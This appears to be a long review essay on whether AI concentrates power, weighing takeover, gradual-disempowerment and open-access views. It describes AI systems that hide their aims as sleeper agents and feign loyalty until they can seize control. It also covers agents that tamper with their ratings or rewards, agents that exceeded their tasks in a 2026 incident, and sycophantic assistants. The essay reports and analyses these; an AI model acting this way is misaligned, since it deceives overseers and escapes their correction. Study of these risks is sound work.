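A chief executive might spread such a hidden loyalty by ordering AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until an army bought one of them. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. The proposed safeguards are audits of the models, their training data and the code that trained them, along with security measures that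 also apply to senior executives. Auditors would struggle most when the company's technology is far ahead of their own, which is also when audits matter most.

A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that by 2030 a leading company might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times a person's hours, the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. This assumes that AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, the workforce would shrink to the equivalent of 5 to 50 million people, still far more than any conspirator has ever had. Such a workforce could look for loopholes in a constitution or break into the robots an army already uses.

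To guard against this, Forethought wants companies to share their capabilities with several independent bodies and disclose how they use their computing power. It also wants governments to avoid merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Sharing is also risky, because a system that can break into an army's computers is dangerous whoever controls it. Ball objects to the most radical kind of decentralisation for this reason, arguing that power is also badly distributed if any malicious individual can easily harm millions.

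The obvious weakness of these safeguards is that a powerful leader could remove them. Davidson and his co-authors admit this but argue that removing some of them would take more than one person, and that many leaders would never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity arose. They also argue that leaders who don't yet know who will come out ahead have a reason to bind everyone, including themselves. They hope safeguards can reduce the risk to very low levels, but that reason disappears once somebody is clearly ahead, so success depends on acting early. It also depends on governments imposing rules on the heads of government who pose much of the danger.

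### Oil and the intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a few people could stop needing the rest without any conspiracy. As AI improves, ordinary companies stop hiring junior staff, then replace the people above them, and eventually need hardly anyone. Companies and governments that earn their income from AI then have little reason to pay, educate or look after people. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which some countries with a lot of oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations. A government funded by oil has less need for a productive population that it can tax.

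In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. The LessWrong forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* extends the argument to strikes and boycotts, which work only while people's labour is scarce enough to matter. Its conclusion is more about power than income, because people with nothing to withhold cannot defend whatever income they receive.

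There is evidence that oil wealth hinders democracy, but it is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He proposed that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say, and that these governments can also afford larger security forces. He also proposed that oil wealth may fail to draw people into the industrial and service jobs that, on some theories, lead them to demand democracy.

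Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in much more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some from 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy began only in the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took the profits that foreign oil companies had previously kept. They argued that averaging in the earlier period hides the effect.

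If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the income matters as well as where it comes from. A government that let AI companies keep most of their profits would still need to tax its people, though the companies might not need those people. Institutions also matter. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, and Drago and Laine treat it as evidence that a country can escape the curse. They recommend strengthening democratic institutions before AI takes over most work, spreading AI tools that keep people useful, and developing ways to defend against AI disasters without putting one body in charge.

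Rich Gulf monarchies are a harder case for both sides. Their rulers have needed little tax from citizens, yet have given them free health care, subsidies and government jobs. This suggests rulers can share wealth with people they don't need as workers. But these rulers still have reason to fear unrest, and they have been much less generous to foreign workers, who do much of the labour and whom they can deport. Oil never replaced soldiers or police. If AI did, rulers could also lose their reason to buy citizens' loyalty, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. It can't show how large the danger is, because no state has ever been able to do without people.

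### Estimates of the risk

Nobody today is close to controlling the world. Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in which the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) tried to estimate how far AI might change this. Nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23%.

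That figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment to the controller. Someone who saw a 50% chance of the first and, if it happened, a 50% chance of the second would put the chance of the whole sequence at about 6%. Davidson would presumably think the first more likely than that, since he told the European Center for Populism Studies, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that he saw perhaps a 50% chance of extremely rapid advances in AI within five years.

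The threshold of 25 people also excludes many cases that could be just as bad for everyone else, such as rule by a party of a thousand families. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set no number and instead ask whether a small group has severely disempowered most people in a way that has become entrenched.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of the risk that nonplus describes. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, though that is still roughly a third of the total. The figure is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. That obstacle is smaller when the head of government is the company's partner,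 which helps explain why such an alliance ranks so high.

These numbers are largely one person's judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers tend to trust a probability because most published forecasts come from a tested method, whereas forecasts of an AI catastrophe don't. They are writing about estimates of existential risk from AI, but the 23% has the same problem, because there are no past superintelligences from which to count how often a small group took over.

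The reasons behind the estimates are easier to examine than the percentages. For example, a government's power to stop a company depends on whether officials know what the company's best systems can do and whether the government relies on those systems for defence. If the government does rely on them, the company's share of the risk should be higher than 8%.

### Rivals, voters and untrustworthy machines

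A takeover would be harder with several strong AI companies than with one. Forethought agrees but thinks that executives or senior officials could still exploit their positions. If an army buys all its robots from one supplier, the existence of other suppliers offers little protection. A small lead could also grow quickly once AI does AI research better than people, because the leading company would improve its systems faster than the others. Where progress is slower, competitors have time to catch up, so competition offers more protection.

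Other states may not be a reliable check either. Davidson and his co-authors worry that very rapid AI progress could make one country so dominant that whoever seized power there could go on to control the rest of the world. A rival with nuclear weapons might still deter an invasion, but it could do little about a coup inside another nuclear power. Rival states can also add to the danger, since an autocracy winning the AI race is one of the two largest routes to the concentration of power that rivals are supposed to prevent. Fear of that route may also lead a democratic government to centralise its own AI development, which would make the other route, a coup at home, easier.

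AI could also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a scenario that resembles George Orwell's *1984* and a good one in which people use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their earlier statements. Such checks currently take time and expertise. Making them easier would help voters punish dishonest politicians whom they can still remove from office, but it would help much less against a leader who could ignore the vote.

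People also won't lose their usefulness all at once. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect full automation overnight, so for a while a ruler would still need engineers, power-plant operators and people to make computer chips, who could refuse to help. But ten thousand engineers are easier to watch than ten million workers, and their loyalty is cheaper to buy. Most people may therefore lose the power to insist on safeguards well before rulers can do without human help entirely.

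A would-be dictator's most serious practical problem may be having to trust AI systems with weapons and her own protection. She couldn't easily ask other people to supervise them, because most people would oppose what she was doing. Ball cites the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had neither anticipated nor authorised. A careful plotter might decide that such systems are too risky to use. That would leave only reckless plotters, who would gain power if the plan worked but share the damage with everyone else if it failed.

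For the same reason, an attempted takeover would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The plotter would have to disable the safeguards that make AI refuse illegal orders and remove the people who might notice a problem. Forethought warns that a coup might succeed at first with systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves. If the systems initially handed power to the plotter, that would be some evidence of loyalty, but they might also be keeping her in place because other governments would rather negotiate with a human.

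## The view that those in charge will lose control as well

If a dictator seized power using AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, she would have advanced the systems' goals instead of her own. Some researchers think anyone who runs a sufficiently capable system could lose control this way, including an elected government or a careful company. Others expect controllers to lose control even if every system obeys, because companies and states will hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals until nobody can direct the result. If either group is right, AI amplifies its controllers' aims only for a while, and the right to choose the objective matters less than Kasy supposes.

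### How a system could end up with a goal nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the first view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping advanced AI under control, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

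Their argument starts from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside an AI system until its behaviour scores well. Developers don't write a goal into the system, so any goal it ends up pursuing is a by-product. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to handle complaints, and raters approve the answers that help customers. An agent that aims only for the raters' approval would score as well as one that aims to help customers, if the two aims called for the same answer in every training case. The company would learn which agent it had only when the agent got a chance to win approval without helping, for instance by altering the record of its ratings.

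Soares compares this with evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he explained that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily but now leads people to Oreos and Doritos. What people pursued had always differed slightly from what helped them survive, and new technology made the difference large. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to carry over just as badly, because "You don't get what you train for." In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's argument that it would have been very hard to predict ice cream or sex with contraception from the fact that natural selection had shaped human minds.

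An unpredictable goal isn't necessarily dangerous, but almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer interruptions. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the trade-off between the two, uses it to argue that a misaligned system would have a strong incentive to disempower people, because it would gain a great deal by doing so and, if it were far more capable than people, would lose little.

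Suppose an agent can achieve 60% of its goal under human supervision, all of it if it takes control, and none of it if it tries and fails. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. Until then, the agent does best by behaving as a loyal one would, so years of good behaviour would not show the developers whether it was loyal. An agent that could achieve 99% of its goal under supervision would have almost no reason to try. The argument therefore applies mainly to open-ended goals, which more resources can always advance.

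Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is less sure of disaster but also worries about AI that is both highly capable and able to act independently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues warn that an agent that learns from rewards might get the most reward by seizing control of the rewards and stopping people from regaining control. They propose building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world.

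Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables where readers would expect evidence. One of their book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The company has an obvious interest in dismissing the book, but the complaint is partly fair. The evolution analogy, for example, omits the important fact that developers can inspect AIs and retrain the ones that stray, which had no equivalent in our ancestors' evolution. That helps only with faults developers can detect, however, and the agent waiting for better odds would show none.

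The argument makes it plausible that a system could acquire a goal nobody chose and that its developers could miss it, but it does not establish how likely this is. *Misalignment or misuse?* concedes that settling the question would take extensive empirical evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also warn, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not support the whole path. For instance, the agent incidents of 2026 are evidence that systems can exceed their instructions, but they do not show that one could take over a country and keep it.

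### Losing control when every system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control even if every AI system obeyed. Training that reliably produced the intended goal would therefore resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's concern but not theirs. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without people's work and thought. They consider the second reason more important, and easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.

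Competition could change this even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose a town has 100 firms, each of which pays its staff €4 million a year. One firm replaces its staff with AI that costs €3 million, saving €1 million. Its former workers spend less, which costs the town's firms €2 million in profit, but the firm that dismissed them loses only €20,000 of that. Every other firm has the same reason to automate. Once they all have, each has saved €1 million but lost €2 million. A firm that had kept its staff would be even worse off, because it would have lost nearly €2 million and saved nothing. The AI suppliers now receive €300 million a year that used to pay the town's workers, and they spend it on things like chips and electricity.

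Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but they face few such costs for AI. And if students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and firms that can't find translators will buy the AI sooner. Wages might rise for a while before they collapse, so people could feel prosperous while they still had the power to object.

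The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing quickly.

### Why one part of society might not rescue another

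Culture has so far depended on people to adopt it and pass it on. An ideology that ruins its believers' lives tends to lose followers, which limits the damage it can do. That limit could disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the personality had spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

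In government, voters could still elect politicians, but those politicians could then ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. If the laws became too complicated to read without AI, citizens would have trouble even saying what they objected to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments can't be counted on to restrain markets, or public opinion to restrain governments, because influence among the three can run in any direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. The researchers also think a remedy in one sphere can move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. To protect themselves, they might demand to vote directly on more issues,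 which would give more power to whoever shapes opinion through AI-made media. The government could regulate those media, but it would then have more control over what voters hear.

This is a good reason not to rely on any single remedy, though it doesn't show that all of them together would fail. Most countries already tax companies, hold elections and regulate broadcasters, and each of these measures protects people somewhat from the faults of the others. The question is whether the measures would still do so if nobody needed people's work.

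### Would people let it happen, and would it be bad?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and argues that beliefs about the future change it. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread expectation that AI will make people powerless could cause political upheaval before AI is able to do so. He calls this upheaval a social singularity.

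They do discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, but mainly to argue that AI will weaken all three. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because workers who strike while their employers still need them can win lasting rules. Jedlička is right that many people might see the danger early enough to try. But conflict makes the future harder to predict and doesn't necessarily improve it. For example, a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police.

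Another objection is that economic growth will make people cheap to support, as in the example of the ruler who could keep her schools open for a tenth of her revenue. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that people need land, food and energy, which AI systems may also have a use for. In its model, people are secure only while

D + C > s,

where D is how much the AI depends on people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and s is the share of resources that people need. If D is 8, C is 5 and s is 10, leaving people alone pays. If D falls to 2, it no longer does, however large the economy has become. The paper grants that laws would still protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage.

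The hard question is whether laws would remain binding. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents to act through, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, since AI may have no clear sense of leisure. If so, governments could raise money for redistribution with less loss of work. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the power to vote to survive in form but lose its effect, so this answer assumes much of what they dispute.

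Some critics doubt that losing control would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It also guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues on a discussion forum, compares people's decline with the aristocracy's after the industrial revolution, a decline few people now regret.

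The argument for handing over decisions depends on what the AI is aligned to. A system that reliably did what an insurance company intended could be honest, competent and tireless, yet still refuse valid claims. Barnett's comparison has a similar gap, because the aristocrats' power passed to other people, whose welfare plainly matters. If power passed to AI systems, people would have to trust them to use it well, or believe that the systems' own welfare made up for humans' loss of power.

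### Several parties can lose control at once

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas these disputes often treat it as something that people lose and machines gain. Under the paper's definition, whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals, have a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of their organisation must also pursue compatible goals.

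On this definition, AI can make people lose control without gaining any itself. For example, Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. The judges can't check it all in time, honest litigants can't get a verdict, and the government can't enforce its own laws. Control is always relative to a particular party and goal, so all of these parties can lose it without anyone else gaining it. The firms in the automated town also all lost control. Their software did what they had bought it for, but each firm ended up €1 million poorer.

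The definition is broad enough to cover cases far removed from human extinction, such as an airline chatbot that promised a customer a discount against company policy. Chin and colleagues accept that it has long been possible to lose control in this sense. But the definition does show a weakness in the view of AI as an amplifier. A controller can have a perfectly obedient system and still fail to get what she wants, because other people have obedient systems too.

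### Does talk of machine goals excuse the owners?

People who, like Kasy, see the conflict over AI as one between people can reply that this view places too little responsibility on AI's owners. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, it does so after someone at its own company chose to give it internet access and decided how long to test it and when to launch it. A report about what the agent "wanted" makes the event sound like an escape, and people may ask less about those decisions the more they talk about the machine's goals.

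That is a good warning about blame, but it doesn't show that machines always do what their owners intend. People can also be held responsible for outcomes they didn't intend, as many legal systems do with the owner of a dangerous animal that bites someone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't excuse developers either, since their central claim, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes, covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

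Gradual disempowerment is easier to use as an excuse, because every executive can say that her rivals forced her to automate. But companies influence the rules they compete under. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI developers have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. An executive who lobbied against a rule that would have bound her rivals as well can't fairly say that competition left her no choice.

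### What the experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tests whether the two sides disagree simply because they care about different things. It uses nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other public figures. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

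The researchers paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then looked for the root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
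| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts, and only a ninth are about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether well-behaved systems could contain rogue ones.

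One host chose all these guests, so they don't represent AI researchers, let alone the public. Some of the interviews date back to 2018, when AI systems were far weaker. The study counts arguments without judging whether they are sound, and a talkative guest can contribute several. The language models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the study. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Guests who agree that extinction is terrible may also disagree about how much risk a faster cure for cancer would justify, and an interviewer may never ask. Still, Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months, which also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

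The study also compared arguments about whether the danger comes from human misuse or from machines acting on their own. It found 12 optimistic lines of reasoning and 16 pessimistic ones. Eight of the optimists argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who use it. Seven of the pessimists feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control everyone else. Both groups worry about misuse, and they differ mostly over whether autonomous AI is a real danger as well. "Optimistic" here means only that a speaker doubts AI will destroy humanity, so someone who expects governments and companies to use it for surveillance and manipulation can still count as an optimist.

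## The view that competition and wide access will spread the gains

If AI amplifies the goals of those who control it, its effects depend largely on how many people control some of it. Optimists expect that a very large number will. A ruler with a robot army is frightening partly because nobody else has one, whereas more than a billion people already use chatbots for their own purposes. Cheap and widely available AI would amplify those purposes too. Optimists think this can work even if AI companies aren't benevolent, as long as the companies have to compete to please users, some models can't be withdrawn by their owners, and institutions have time to adapt.

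### Rivals, published models and personal assistants

A user who dislikes one chatbot's price or manner can try another within minutes. Open-weight models further limit a company's hold over its users. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run and modify the models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that a country that relies on foreign technology can use these models to keep sensitive data at home, and that the developer can't cut off access.

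Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, grants that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but he writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that "good intentions are not a governance system". He thinks progress and legitimacy both come from broad participation. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that China's success with open-weight models makes it futile to treat AI as a national secret or to promise to deploy less of it. It recommends steering AI away from consolidating power rather than slowing AI down.

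Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulation. On the Lex Fridman podcast in 2024, he compared them to spam filters. In his view, an AI system used to persuade someone would first have to get past that person's own assistant, which could be just as capable.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. As Thompson (2026) puts it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they place AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and those products won't make much difference until organisations change how they work. Electricity took about 40 years to raise factories' productivity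 noticeably. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little, and the big improvement came when owners redesigned the whole factory around small motors.

Such delays would give courts, regulators and employers time to learn, though they could waste it. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, outlines the essay's other main claim, that people and organisations will keep control of AI and that controlling it will become a growing part of their jobs. Both claims leave room for government action. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence" and to protect the free press and fair labour markets.

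The speed of AI adoption varies by field. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Programmers can start using a new model the day it appears, but hospitals take longer. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The United Nations panel says it saved thousands from blindness in combination with an existing care network that followed up on the results, which is consistent with Toyama's argument that technology amplifies the capacity people and institutions already have.

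So the historical comparison fits hospitals and schools much better than software. But most routes to a sudden takeover depend on software, such as AI that does AI research or breaks into an army's computers, and slow adoption in hospitals would not delay either of these.

### Cheaper models and more users

The price of a given AI capability has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the price of achieving a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT put the figure at 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress*. If the price kept falling at even the lowest of these rates, a task that costs €1 today would cost less than a cent in three years.

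Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price, since chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. The rest comes from better methods and competition between sellers. But the price is falling for capabilities that the best models had some time ago. Gundlach and his colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run, so the newest capabilities can stay expensive even as last year's become almost free.

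Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. How much that matters depends on how fast the leading models improve. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the four-month lag holds for these tasks, the best open model can complete tasks about half to two-thirds as long as the best closed model can. That gap hardly matters to most users, but it would matter much more to an army or a company trying to stop a rival that had automated its own research.

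The number of users is less disputed. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the company's users at around one billion by September 2026. Use is much lower in poorer countries.

### Choosing a product without choosing its objective

These figures show that many people have access to AI, but not that they control it. A user can choose between products but can't choose what any of them is optimised for. For example, if every social network maximises engagement, switching between them changes little.

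Competition to please users can make an assistant worse for them. Suppose two assistants review a plan for a restaurant that will probably fail. One explains why, and the other praises the plan. If most would-be owners prefer the praise, the candid assistant loses customers, and its developer has a reason to make it more flattering. The United Nations panel reports that chatbots that reinforce whatever users believe have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Competition works better for coding assistants, because a company that buys one soon finds out whether the code runs.

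LeCun's spam filter has the same weakness. An assistant that an advertising company gives away might block everyone else's manipulation but let the company's own through. The assistant protects the user only if she, or someone she trusts, decides what it filters.

Equal access also needn't mean equal gains, as Toyama argued about computers. In an interview republished on Schneier on Security as *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Schneier says AI can help anyone commit tax fraud, but the amount is roughly proportional to income, so the rich gain more from it.

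Optimists can reply that users set part of the objective. Someone can tell a chatbot to be blunt, and it will usually comply. With an open model, a patients' group could go further and retrain it to give the advice its members need. Most members wouldn't need to know how to retrain a model, as long as somebody they trusted did. The United Nations panel explains that how much outsiders can change depends on what the developer publishes.

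| What the developer publishes | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing substantial | None | The most possible, but still insufficient |
| The final model | Medium | Almost none |
| The model and some of what is needed to reproduce it | Medium to high | Almost none |
| The whole development process | The most possible | Almost none |

The last kind is rare.

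### Who owns the computing power

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, objected in November 2026 that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way* reports the speech but gives no source for the number. It probably comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Türk may have got it second-hand, since Turkey's industry minister has also spoken of five companies and 70%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye minister warns AI responsibility cannot be delegated*.

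Epoch AI's estimate draws on company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories, and leaves out smuggled chips. More importantly, it measures who owns chips, not who uses them. *AI Chip Owners* attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that rents it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are the five companies that use the most computing power to develop leading models. By Epoch AI's central estimates, their AI laboratories together used the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the computing power operating worldwide, if the total was equivalent to about 16 million H100s, as Epoch AI's main scenario assumes. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

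Türk's figure is therefore about right for ownership, but it understates how many companies decide what the chips do. Amazon doesn't choose the objective of a model that Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips. It could still raise the rent or end the contract, and it owns part of Anthropic. In TRT World's *Turkish minister warns of AI ‘domination’ as economists decry ‘techno-feudalism’*, the economist Tommaso Valletti describes Microsoft as OpenAI's part-owner, supplier and competitor. He says nobody would let the three largest phone makers own shares in each other's phone production. Companies tied together this way may compete less than one would expect from the number of chatbots.

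Optimists can point out that total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the five owners' capacity grew about ninefold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while everyone else's grew about sixfold. Other organisations therefore have much more computing power than before, but a smaller share of the total. This helps a university that needs enough chips to run a useful model more than it helps anyone who hopes to compete with the leaders.

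Leading developers' share of the world's computing power may also rise. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and expand a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue unless the economy were transformed.

### Open models on rented chips

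People who download an open model still need a machine to run it. A small model runs on a laptop, but the most capable open models need expensive chips, which most users rent, often from the same large cloud companies that serve OpenAI and Anthropic. The hourly price of renting these chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. A school that runs an open model on rented chips has to compete with them for those chips. Chips are also harder to buy in some places than others. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says more than 150 countries have no data centre suited to advanced AI development.

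New open models also depend on someone paying to train them. If the companies that publish models stopped doing so, users could keep the ones they have but would have no right to better ones. The existing models would quickly fall behind. At the rate the panel cites, closed models could handle tasks three to eight times as long after a year.

### Wide access for people with harmful aims

If cheap AI amplifies everyone's goals, it also amplifies those of fraudsters and terrorists. Anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see or stop this. Poorer countries may suffer most. The United Nations panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may miss local crimes, such as scams involving East Africa's mobile payment systems.

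Narayanan replies that restricting AI to a few organisations makes catastrophic risks worse because the shocks come more suddenly. If banks face many clumsy AI-assisted attacks over several years, they repair their weaknesses one by one. If only a few companies had such systems until somebody stole one, the banks would face a capable attacker without that practice. He adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments, which makes society less resilient.

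This argument is persuasive for harms that people can survive and learn from, such as most fraud and many cyberattacks. It is much weaker for dangers like an engineered virus, because the first successful attack could kill millions before anyone learned from it. Closed models aren't safe either, since the panel considers their developers' safeguards insufficient. But if developers discover a dangerous use of a closed model, they can block it, whereas they can't recall an open model.

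### What would support the optimists

Easy switching is the most promising part of the optimists' case, because someone who changes chatbots doesn't have to bring her friends along, as she would with a social network. Switching will get harder if an assistant holds years of her correspondence, plans and habits. If people could take all of this to a competitor, and companies improved their terms because customers were leaving, that would be good evidence for the optimists.

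Users would also need a say in an AI system's objective for competition and wide access to spread the gains. For example, a student might tell an assistant to make her solve problems herself and to end each session after half an hour. If it did so even when this cost its developer money, she would have meaningful control over its objective. Sanders and Schneier want governments to build public AI systems that private companies would have to match on price, availability and ethical standards. Competition might then improve assistants' goals as well as their performance.

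Sanders also fears that people who refuse to use AI will leave its power to their opponents. People in Massachusetts file about 8,000 bills each year, and he has worked on a tool that helps campaigners there find the ones that matter to them and understand the legal language. A large company already pays lobbyists to do this, so the tool may help a tenants' group more than it helps the company. The evidence would be stronger if such groups went on to win changes in the law that they would otherwise have failed to get.

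Finally, the gains would have to reach people who own no part of an AI company. The patients in India who kept their sight are a clear case. Evidence about pay and jobs is less encouraging. The United Nations panel reports that relative employment fell among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, though the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers. The Danish result is reassuring about job losses, but it also means that AI had hardly raised pay there.

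## Whether AI systems do what their controllers want

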